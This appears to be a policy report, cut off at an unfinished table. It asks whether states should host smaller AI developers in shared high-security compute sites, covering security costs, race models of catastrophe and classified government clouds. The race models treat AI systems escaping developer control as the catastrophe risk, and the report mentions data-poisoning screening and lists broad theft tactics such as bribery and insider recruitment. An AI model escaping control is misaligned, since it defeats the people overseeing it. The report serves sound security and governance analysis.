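Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, including 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and six they added that are specific to know-how. They drew on a literature review and input from 20 experts.

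A shared site blocks only some of these attacks. Seven of the 44 work through people, such as by bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate or drawing out an employee in conversation, and a secure building does little to stop them. Nine depend on physical access, and another nine on surveillance or unusual access to data and networks. A hardened site helps against many of those 18, but it protects only insights that never leave it. The additions to the list include former employees and strangers who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because they exploit the defender's mistakes.

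The framework has five levels for insights, to match those for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypted laptops, security training and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved fixed offices, may not use outside AI coding assistants, and need approval for foreign travel. At level 5, staff may not work remotely on protected insights at all, and the developer may have to house them at or beside the site.

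The main defense is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no single employee can give away everything. This is much harder for a small developer. From level 4, each compartment needs its own encryption keys and an independent assessment, so costs rise with the number of compartments even if the firm's compute stays the same. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments cannot work in any other. A large company might have separate people for model architecture, training data and deployment, but in a small team the same few researchers often handle all three.

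A developer could protect its insights less than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a firm that keeps its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This would greatly reduce a tenant's residual cost. A reasonable argument for it is that a thief with stolen weights has a working model at once, while a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and may soon go out of date.

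The states that secure sites are designed to keep out have chips, data and engineers, and could apply a stolen technique to every model they train afterwards. A smaller developer's techniques may also be its most valuable asset, because it cannot outspend its rivals. The experts disagreed about physical measures such as acoustic shielding. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states.

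### Training data and models in service

Training data needs protection mainly against tampering. RAND notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief can get much of it elsewhere. The SL5 Standard's screening for planted data covers text, images, code and everything else a model might take in, and people must review what it flags.

Tenants could benefit from sharing the screening tools, since few small developers could fund the research needed to make them reliable. Deciding whether an odd-looking file is an attack or just unusual data is harder to share, because the tenant's own staff know best what they meant to collect. The cost of this review depends on how much data the developer brings in and how often the tools raise false alarms.

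After training, a developer that wants ordinary customers also has to pay to secure a second environment for the copy of the model that serves them. RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts models in commercial use from full isolation and says that securing them at SL5 needs more research. It recommends tamper-resistant devices that would run a model without releasing its weights. Gekker and colleagues propose similar hardware, which they think could allow models to operate even in highly sensitive national security settings. Neither would stop customers from copying a model's behavior by collecting large numbers of its answers, so the developer has to limit and monitor queries itself.

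If the copy of a model that serves users runs in a less secure cloud, the shared facility protects the model only until its release, because a capable state can wait and steal it from that cloud.

### Research time

Isolation also slows research, and this delay does not appear in a security budget. Researchers inside an air gap cannot look up a software package, ask an outside expert or use an online coding assistant. They are also banned from interactive coding beside the weights, so even a small correction has to go through testing and signing before they can see whether it works.

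The only public evidence on how much time this takes is opinion. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would affect productivity, collaboration and culture, and gave widely different estimates of how costly or necessary those measures were. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought that was neither necessary nor feasible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting insights than when protecting weights, because protecting insights restricts conversations and daily work.

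*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, is more optimistic. It argues that a lab can do much of the preparation for an air gap early with little effect on its developers, for example by installing extra network cables that nobody uses yet or recording (with consent) which websites staff rely on. That would shorten the disruption, but the post acknowledges that the final stage hurts productivity.

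The pace of algorithmic progress gives a rough way to compare delay with wasted compute. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, finishing a model five weeks late is about as bad as wasting 10 percent of the compute, because a rival that starts five weeks later can match the result with about 10 percent less. A five-week delay does not seem extreme for a team learning an isolated system, though nobody has published a measurement from such a site.

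Small developers may lose more time than large ones when working inside an air gap, because a leading lab can install its own best model there to help write code. A smaller developer would have to use whatever model it had built or could download. The host could narrow this difference by providing good open models to every tenant.

### A worked example

The earlier illustration of economies of scale treated security as a single cost. The example below splits that cost into parts, using invented figures only to show how the parts interact.

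Suppose that securing a site costs $1,000 million a year, whatever its size, and that each developer has a residual cost of $150 million. A variable security cost, for items such as shielded racks and chip inspection, adds 5 percent of compute spending. Each developer pays for its own compute in every case. Its security cost as a share of that spending is then:

**(F ÷ n + R) ÷ C + v + w**

Here F is the facility cost, n the number of tenants that split it equally, R the residual cost, C the developer's compute spending, v the variable rate and w the share of compute lost to the site's restrictions. If the government pays for the site's security, F is zero for the tenant.

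| Case | Site | Residual | Variable | Waste | Total | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn developer, alone | $1,000M | $150M | $2,000M | – | $3,150M | 7.9% |
| $1bn developer, alone | $1,000M | $150M | $50M | – | $1,200M | 120% |
| $1bn developer, free shared site | – | $150M | $50M | – | $200M | 20% |
| $1bn developer, one of five tenants under cost recovery | $200M | $150M | $50M | – | $400M | 40% |
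| $1bn developer, free shared site that wastes 10% of compute | – | $150M | $50M | $100M | $300M | 30% |

These developers are sizable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. If the chips last four years, the $1 billion developer has about one such cluster and the $40 billion developer about 40. Some of the paper's cost figures come from a consultancy, so the comparison is approximate.

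The free site cuts the small developer's security costs from 120 percent of its compute spending to 20 percent, but the large developer pays only 7.9 percent. Both pay a variable cost of 5 percent, so the gap comes from the residual cost of $150 million, which is 15 percent of the small developer's compute spending and 0.4 percent of the large developer's. The large developer also pays 2.5 percent for its own site. To match the large developer's share, the small developer would have to cut its residual cost to about $29 million. A shared service for vetting staff or monitoring laptops might reduce this cost, but further spending on the building would not.

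Under cost recovery, each tenant's share depends heavily on how many tenants there are. Two tenants would each pay 70 percent and ten would each pay 30, but the share could never fall below 20. Two tenants are as plausible as ten, since few smaller developers may be near enough to the frontier to need such a site. But if the $40 billion developer joined the five small ones and the host charged by compute used, each small tenant would pay about 22 percent. The large developer's share would fall only from 7.9 percent to 7.6, which seems too little to persuade it to give up its own site.

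A large developer that isolated its own site to the same standard might also lose 10 percent of its compute, so the gap between small and large developers would stay at about 12 points. But isolation puts both behind rivals that accept weaker security. A small developer deciding whether to move into the shared facility would compare its 30 percent with its security costs outside, where it may be doing very little about state attackers.

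Hosting also helps very small developers less. Even if the site were free, a startup that spends $100 million on compute would face residual security costs equal to 155 percent of that spending. It could lower those costs by accepting weaker protection for its staff, offices and know-how, but then it would not have the security the site was meant to provide.

### The commercial alternative

The 120 percent figure overstates the benefit of a state-hosted site, because hardly any small developer would build its own data center. Most would rent from a cloud provider, which already spreads the cost of the site across its customers.

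Suppose, in the example, that a cloud provider spends the same $1 billion on site security and spreads it over $50 billion of rented compute. Rent rises by 2 percent, and the small developer's total security cost comes to 22 percent. A free government site would save the developer two percentage points, or $20 million a year. A government site that charged five tenants the full cost would bring the total to 40 percent, compared with 22 percent in the cloud.

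This comparison works only where the provider's other customers can use the same protected halls. It holds best at SL1 and SL2, and perhaps for parts of SL3. It may later hold for parts of SL4, because the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, which a provider could offer in ordinary data centers. In mid-2024, RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production.

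Cloud providers cannot spread the cost of SL5 across their ordinary customers, because an online shop has no use for a network with no outside connections. The few customers that need isolation would have to pay for it. A cloud provider with five of them would have the same 40 percent problem as the government, and would also need to make a profit. A state host has no obvious cost advantage over a private one at that level, but it can accept a loss, build before there is enough demand, and draw on equipment and intelligence that private firms cannot get. The case for state-hosted compute is therefore mainly a case for a subsidy and for access to state resources. A government could provide some of both by paying a cloud provider to build the isolated site.

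### How far the arithmetic goes

This kind of reasoning can identify which costs matter and how they interact, but not how large they are. If the residual cost is $30 million, the small developer in the free site would pay 8 percent, almost exactly the large developer's share. If it is $400 million, the small developer would pay 45 percent.

The result also depends on both developers having the same residual cost. If the large one spent 20 times as much on securing its people, offices and code, or $3 billion, its total would rise to 15 percent and the gap would shrink to five points. The large developer's residual cost is probably somewhere between these two cases. Vetting and laptops cost roughly in proportion to staff, but RAND's higher levels also call for a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and can find unknown software flaws by itself, and a small firm cannot scale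 such a team down to a twentieth of the size.

Growth would ease the burden of fixed security costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If the small developer's compute spending grew that fast for one year while its fixed security costs stayed the same, security's share in the free site would fall from 20 percent to about 9 percent. A developer that grew more slowly than the leaders would see less relief, and a more capable model would probably attract more determined thieves.

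Developers that rent all their chips should be able to provide better numbers. They already pay the security costs that would stay with them separately from their rent, so their accounts would show roughly what they spend on vetting, devices, code review and a security team at their current level of security. A host could ask applicants for these figures before deciding whether to spend more on the building or on services that reach developers' own offices.

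## Formal models of whether subsidized security brings more developers and a faster race

A state that pays for a small developer's security also makes that developer a stronger competitor, which could backfire. Cheaper security may let more developers reach the frontier, more rivals may make each developer less careful about accidents, and less care makes a catastrophe more likely. Researchers have studied the later steps of this argument with formal models. They specify what each developer wants and can do, then work out what they would all choose. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

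In these models, safety means effort to prevent accidents, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, and does not include protection against theft. The models are therefore relevant to the side effects of a security subsidy, but its effect on theft must be calculated separately.

### Whether cheaper security brings in more developers

A subsidy attracts new developers only if the cost of security was keeping them away. It probably isn't at present, since a startup can train a model with ordinary cloud security, and even the leading firms appear to operate without SL4 security. The cost would become a barrier if governments or large customers required a high level of security. In that case, the subsidy would mostly bring back developers that the requirement had shut out, and the number of rivals might end up no higher than before the requirement.

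Chips, researchers and capital may also limit entry before security does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an AI system as a product made from inputs and looks for chokepoints and market power in the supply chain for those inputs. A developer that can't get chips gains little from a free secure building.

A standard contest model shows roughly how much security's share of the costs matters. Suppose n equal rivals spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Each then earns an average profit of the prize divided by n². New rivals enter until that profit no longer covers the fixed cost of taking part.

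Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is $100 billion and each developer's fixed cost is $4 billion, including $1 billion for security. Five developers enter, because each earns $4 billion, just enough to cover the fixed cost. A sixth would earn only $2.8 billion, so it would stay out even if the state paid for all its security and reduced its fixed cost to $3 billion. If security made up $2 billion of the $4 billion, the same policy would bring in two more developers. The worry that subsidies will attract more developers is therefore strongest at SL5, where security is expensive, and weak at the levels that cloud providers already sell cheaply.

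### Why more rivals may take less care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this problem that later work has extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

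A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Adding teams therefore shrinks the cost of carelessness and leaves the gain unchanged. The chance of disaster is

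**1 − μ ÷ (e × n)**

or zero where that would be negative. With μ and e both at 1, three teams face a 67 percent chance of disaster and ten face 90 percent. If skill matters more and the teams are friendlier (μ = 4, e = 0.5), three teams are completely safe and ten face 20 percent.

The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the formula for this case gives a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. At low values of μ, extra teams still raise the chance of disaster.

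The version of the model in which everyone's capability is public is the most useful for judging help to smaller developers. In it, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A subsidy that brings in a team far behind doesn't change the leader's choice, but one that moves the second team closer to the leader makes the leader choose less safety. Extra teams raise the danger in the model because newcomers draw their capability from the same range as everyone else, so the top two teams tend to be closer together when there are more teams. Real newcomers with small budgets, however, would mostly start well behind.

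Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers, the opposite of helping more teams compete.

### When cheaper inputs raise safety and when they lower it

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model subsidies directly. Each developer buys compute at some price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's share of total performance is its chance of winning the race, and its safety determines the odds that it avoids a disaster that would hurt everyone. The two are linked:

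**performance = B × (performance compute)^β**

**safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ**

A and B measure a developer's productivity, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of output grows with compute. θ, the key parameter, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

For identical developers, cheaper compute raises safety if θ is below α/β and lowers it if θ is above. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 percent, because the added danger from a stronger system outweighs the extra safety work. Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, though they also cite an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved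 at similar rates as they grew.

Unlike cheaper compute, a subsidy for fixed security costs doesn't change the price of the next hour of computing once a developer is in the race, so in this model it gives the developer no reason to shift spending between performance and safety. Only security costs that grow with compute, such as shielded racks and chip inspection, add to that price. If isolation wastes some of the compute, hosting could even raise the effective price, and so may bring in more developers while slowing each one down.

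Jensen and colleagues also ask whom to subsidize. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and whichever receives the subsidy pays half price. When θ is low and either developer can cause the disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because with a narrower gap it doesn't need to cut corners. When θ is moderately high, helping the stronger one is better, because a larger lead lets it be careful. When θ is higher still, the best policy in these examples is no subsidy. A program for smaller developers would normally help the weaker competitor, so it works best in the case that Jensen and colleagues consider less likely.

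A very large subsidy has a different effect. If it makes one developer's compute cheap enough, rivals can hardly compete and that developer can spend freely on safety, so the chance of a disaster approaches zero. This is an argument for subsidizing a single developer, but it assumes that developers care only about beating their rivals. The result would not strictly hold if they also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

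Subsidizing the more careful of two developers doesn't reliably help either. If the careful developer is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve, subsidizing it is better only if the two disagree greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is instead the one that would lose more in a disaster, subsidizing its less careful rival is often better. The rival races less aggressively when it has an advantage, but helping the careful developer can push the rival to take more risks.

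These findings are less firm than proofs because Jensen and colleagues calculated equilibria numerically at many parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at every one. Most of the cases have two players, and none lets a developer enter or leave the race, so the model can't show how many developers a subsidy would attract.

### Newer models disagree about the number of rivals

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) most clearly supports the worry. It models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

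A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and for N competing labs it is

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. Adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from which to take the prize. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Under a common rule that binds everyone, it would be 0.25 percent.

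In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half of their compute on capability research. The direction of the effect is more informative than the figures. The baseline assumes that adding labs does not change the industry's total danger if all labs choose the same speed. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

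Every lab in the model has the same compute, and a newcomer enters with a full-sized frontier program. A developer with a fraction of that compute should add much less competitive pressure, so Gan's numbers probably overstate the effect of a modest subsidy.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a firm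 whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes at that critical number. Extra money always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can still reduce the risk, because they can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but with many firms it increases the risk. A security subsidy that frees up part of a developer's budget would have the same effect. It might make a race among three developers safer but a race among ten more dangerous, so the number of developers the subsidy attracts matters as much as its size.

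An earlier paper by one of the same economists reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that loosening restrictions on a technology costs nothing and makes it stronger, but causes a catastrophe if anyone passes an unknown threshold. Under these assumptions, two rivals are the worst case. With more players, a small increase in one player's strength is less likely to change who wins, so each has less to gain from loosening restrictions further. The papers differ because in the later one, every dollar spent on speed is a dollar less for safety, and budgets shrink as the number of firms grows.

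Polborn's result holds when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. His equilibrium condition implies that three rivals are worse than two once the most eager player's gain from winning instead of losing safely is greater than its harm from the catastrophe. His model also always has an equilibrium in which everyone is completely reckless.

His other main finding, which may matter more for a subsidy, is that all players end up at the same level of restraint, and the most reckless player alone determines what that level can be. The others gain nothing by holding back, since their caution doesn't lower the shared risk. Which developers a program admits would therefore matter more than how many, and admitting ten careful developers could do less harm than admitting a single reckless one.

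Competition can also increase investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to an AI model to firms that bear safety-related costs, and more competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. However, this result concerns competition among customers rather than developers, and it holds only for harms that the customers have to pay for.

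### Attaching safety rules to access

A government could offer security only to developers that follow safety rules. Jensen and colleagues suggest future work on contracts that give developers a compute discount in exchange for a safety commitment. The other models still show what such a condition would have to include.

Rules about safety effort are partly self-defeating in Gan's model. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a coordinated speed limit would lower it to 4 percent. A host could enforce a speed limit more easily than an outside inspector because it runs the chips and can at least count how many each tenant uses.

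A host's rules bind only its tenants, though, and the largest developers are the least likely to need a host. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. With three labs, a small slowdown by one leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize is more than 3 times as large as everything else each lab would lose in a catastrophe. The threshold rises to 8 times with four labs and 15 times with five. Below the threshold, the rivals speed up. A subsidy that increases the number of labs therefore makes voluntary restraint by its tenants less effective.

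Developers would also refuse conditions that burden them more than the subsidy helps them. In the earlier cost example, free hosting saved a small developer only 2 percent of its compute spending where a commercial cloud could offer the same protection. Few firms would accept a serious speed limit for that. The most reckless developers would be the most likely to refuse, unless the law required everyone to meet the same security level. A mild condition could be worse than none, as the title of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests. That paper models rules as minimum safety levels for firms that build a general AI system and firms that adapt it.

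More ambitiously, the state could enter the race itself. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. A site that rents secure space to commercial developers would have that effect only if the state could also control how fast those developers worked.

### A lead that rivals cannot steal

Better security also protects the leader's advantage, which may ease the pressure to rush. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 87.5 percent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that applies this reasoning to spying, adds that spies probably increase enmity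 between competitors, which also raises the risk of disaster.

Smaller developers matter to this argument because a rival state that can't break into the leading firm can steal from one of them instead. If their models are close to the frontier, the rival can catch up almost as far that way. Securing these developers closes that route, but bringing in new developers at the frontier gives the rival more places to steal from.

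But a lead is also worth more when nobody can steal it. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Gan's results are similar. Doubling the effect of a head start on the odds of winning raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, and halving it lowers the probability to 49 percent. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Theft doesn't have that benefit, because it secretly passes one lab's work to one rival.

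Security also hides progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the stronger firm's capabilities outrun that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, each can hold back without government enforcement because neither wants to trigger the disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival can respond. An isolated site could keep capabilities hidden for longer unless the host reported its tenants' progress.

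The models differ on whether such reports would help. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found two opposing effects, since rivals may learn that they are far apart or close.

It is also uncertain how a rival state would react to losing the chance to steal. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) suggests that a larger American lead over China could reduce racing or prompt China to speed up. A little behavioral evidence supports the second possibility. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. They also responded to their opponent's earlier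 choices. The experiment was simplified, and a state with its own intelligence services and industry may behave quite differently.

### More developers and the chance of a theft

Even if extra rivals didn't change how carefully anyone worked, they would give thieves more targets. In an example with invented probabilities, three developers each face an independent 20 percent chance of having their model stolen in a given year, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. If a subsidy cuts each developer's risk to 5 percent but raises the number of developers to ten, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent.

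| Case | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Expected thefts a year | Chance of losing every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers at 20% each | 49% | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| Ten developers at 5% each, separate sites | 40% | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| Fourteen developers at 5% each, separate sites | 51% | 0.7 | Almost zero |
| Ten in one site with a 5% chance of total breach | 5% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Ten in one site with a 2% chance of total breach, plus a 3% risk each outside it | 28% | 0.5 | 2% |

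With separate sites, the chance of at least one theft rises above its original level once there are fourteen developers, and the expected number of thefts does so at thirteen. Without new entrants, the three original developers, each with a 5 percent chance of theft, would have had a 14 percent chance of at least one theft between them. New entry therefore removes most of the benefit in this example, but the number of developers would have to more than quadruple to cancel it.

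Putting all ten models in one site doesn't change the expected number stolen, but it concentrates the thefts. On average, nineteen years in twenty would pass without a theft, and in the other year a thief would take all ten models. The last row of the table falls between the two extremes and is closer to how hosting would work, because a tenant's staff and offices would remain exposed outside the site.

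Which case is worst depends on the harm. If one stolen model is enough to cause it, for example by helping a terrorist group make a pathogen, the chance of at least one theft matters most, so fourteen separate developers are the worst case and the single site is the best. Lost sales add up model by model, so they depend on the expected number of thefts, which is similar in every row. A total breach is worst when the harm comes from losing every model at once, as when a rival state gains every specialized capability and no developer has an uncompromised model to fall back on.

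The example also treats all models as equally valuable. If the seven newcomers trail the frontier, their models are worth little to a state, and cutting the leaders' risk from 20 percent to 5 percent is nearly all that matters. The newcomers add serious risk only if the subsidy brings them close to the frontier.

Real probabilities would be hard to estimate because most of the top-level state attacks known to RAND's experts never became public. The calculation for separate sites also treats each theft as independent, but one flaw in a widely used chip or program could expose several developers at once.

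Attackers would also have reason to mount a much larger operation against a site that holds ten models than against a site that holds one, so the shared site's risk would probably not stay at 5 percent. If it rose above 6 percent, the ten tenants would lose more models in an average year than the three unprotected developers did.

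## The record of classified government clouds

Classified cloud regions are the closest existing equivalent to a shared hardened site. These are separate parts of commercial clouds that the US government has approved for classified information, and they have no connection to the public cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle all run them, and the oldest opened in 2014. The operators already do much of what a host for private AI developers would have to do, but almost all of the regions' customers work for the government.

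### How a classified region works

US agencies label information Secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Each region handles information up to one of these levels. It works as follows:

1. The company puts the region in its own data centers on its own network. Customers connect over the government's classified networks or private lines. AWS says its Top Secret cloud has complete physical and network isolation.
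2. Only people with security clearances run the machines. AWS uses cleared US citizens around the clock, and Oracle supports its regions from control centers that only cleared staff may enter.
3. Government officials check the region against a long catalog of security controls and accredit it, which means that they formally accept the remaining risk. For Secret data, the Defense Information Systems Agency grants an authorization called Impact Level 6.
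4. The company copies software from its ordinary cloud and inspects it before carrying it across the gap. New services also need approval, so they arrive in batches. AWS reported adding 11 to its first Secret region's authorization some time after the launch.
5. The company runs the hardware, while customers look after their own applications and data. Each application normally needs its own official approval.

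### From the CIA's contract to the Pentagon's

The first classified cloud region grew out of a CIA contract, and a dispute over that contract made many of its terms public. In *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders, reviewed the CIA's choice of Amazon. The CIA wanted a company to install and run a copy of its existing public cloud, modified where necessary, on government premises. The winner had 270 days to begin service and could earn up to $600 million over a base period of about four years.

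The CIA put the cost of Amazon's bid at $148.06 million for start-up work and a set of sample orders, and IBM's at $93.9 million. It decided that Amazon's better technology was worth the 58 percent higher cost. Both companies were bidding for the same isolated system, so the gap does not measure the cost of secrecy. GAO also found the comparison unreliable, because the CIA could not tell how much work Amazon's price covered in one of the samples.

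GAO also objected that the CIA had softened a term for Amazon alone. The contract originally held the operator responsible for keeping viruses out of any software it supplied. After choosing Amazon, the CIA limited this duty to software that Amazon had developed. A small developer can expect similar terms from any host, and would then have to check every outside tool it uses.

A federal judge sided with Amazon in October 2013, according to Nextgov's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013), and the CIA's cloud region opened in 2014. Bids had closed in July 2012, so the process took roughly two years even with a lawsuit. It probably went quickly because Amazon was copying a product it already ran.

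Companies also fought over later, larger contracts. The National Security Agency chose Amazon for a cloud worth up to $10 billion, but GAO upheld a protest from Microsoft and recommended a new evaluation, as GovConWire's *GAO Recommends Review of Microsoft, AWS Bids* reported. The Defense Department tried to give one company a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion, but canceled it in 2021 after lawsuits. Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, divides up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders. A government that picked one company to run a secure AI site would probably face similar challenges, which could delay the site as much as construction would.

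### Language models behind the air gap

Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had put a model based on GPT-4 into an air-gapped cloud that only the US government can reach. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet (Manson 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The project took 18 months and reused an existing Microsoft AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it after it went live. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the agencies received it about 14 months after the public.

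Other models followed. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) traces the arrival of Anthropic's Claude on the Defense Department's classified networks to a 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS. Oracle has since offered language models in its Top Secret regions, according to *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle's Top Secret Classified regions* (Intelligence Community News). *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed deals in May 2026 to bring AI systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others onto its classified networks.

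These models arrive already trained, and agencies have avoided training them further. A model trained on all of an agency's files could reveal a secret to an analyst with no need to know it. German describes the usual solution, in which the system searches only the documents that the analyst is allowed to see and passes the relevant ones to the model. The model uses them to write its answer and does not retain them.

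This arrangement protects the documents, but that is weak evidence that it would protect a model. The companies that trained GPT-4 and Claude also keep copies of those models' weights in ordinary data centers, where they would be easier to steal. A private tenant's main secret would be the model itself, stored nowhere else.

The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centers, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Each company would supply a copy of its model, the Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases. Previously, models could read classified data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models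 on classified data*.

If the plan goes ahead, it will provide the first public evidence of commercial models being trained inside such a site. But the companies would still pretrain the models elsewhere, as they would under RAND's plan for inference sites.

### The newest sites

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. The cloud will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and sites, and support product design, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The announcement does not include capacity, cost or construction time.

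NNSA calls it the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for this kind of data. That qualifier matters because Sandia Lab News (2025) had already reported an award for a team that put a Microsoft Secret cloud on the agency's classified network.

NNSA has been a leading buyer of supercomputers for decades and runs them at its own laboratories, so its decision to rent is significant. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, saying that the government can no longer accept "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle" and that cloud services keep pace with industry. He was speaking at an AWS conference, but his reasoning would apply equally to a state that wanted to offer AI developers up-to-date chips.

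A month later, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced the project that most resembles a secure training site. CoreWeave plans to run its AI cloud in data centers accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed spaces where agencies handle intelligence (CoreWeave, 2026). Its planned services include training as well as inference. Unlike most earlier projects, this one would bring in a company whose main business is AI computing and which already rents chips to the biggest AI labs. Leidos would handle accreditation support, security design and cyber operations, which *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes as the parts a commercial cloud provider cannot do.

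The intended customers are intelligence and defense agencies. The companies have not published a capacity, price or opening date, and say that deployment will depend on mission needs and federal appropriations. The project is still a plan, so it is not yet evidence that such a site works.

| Project | Capacity | Cost | Time | Users |
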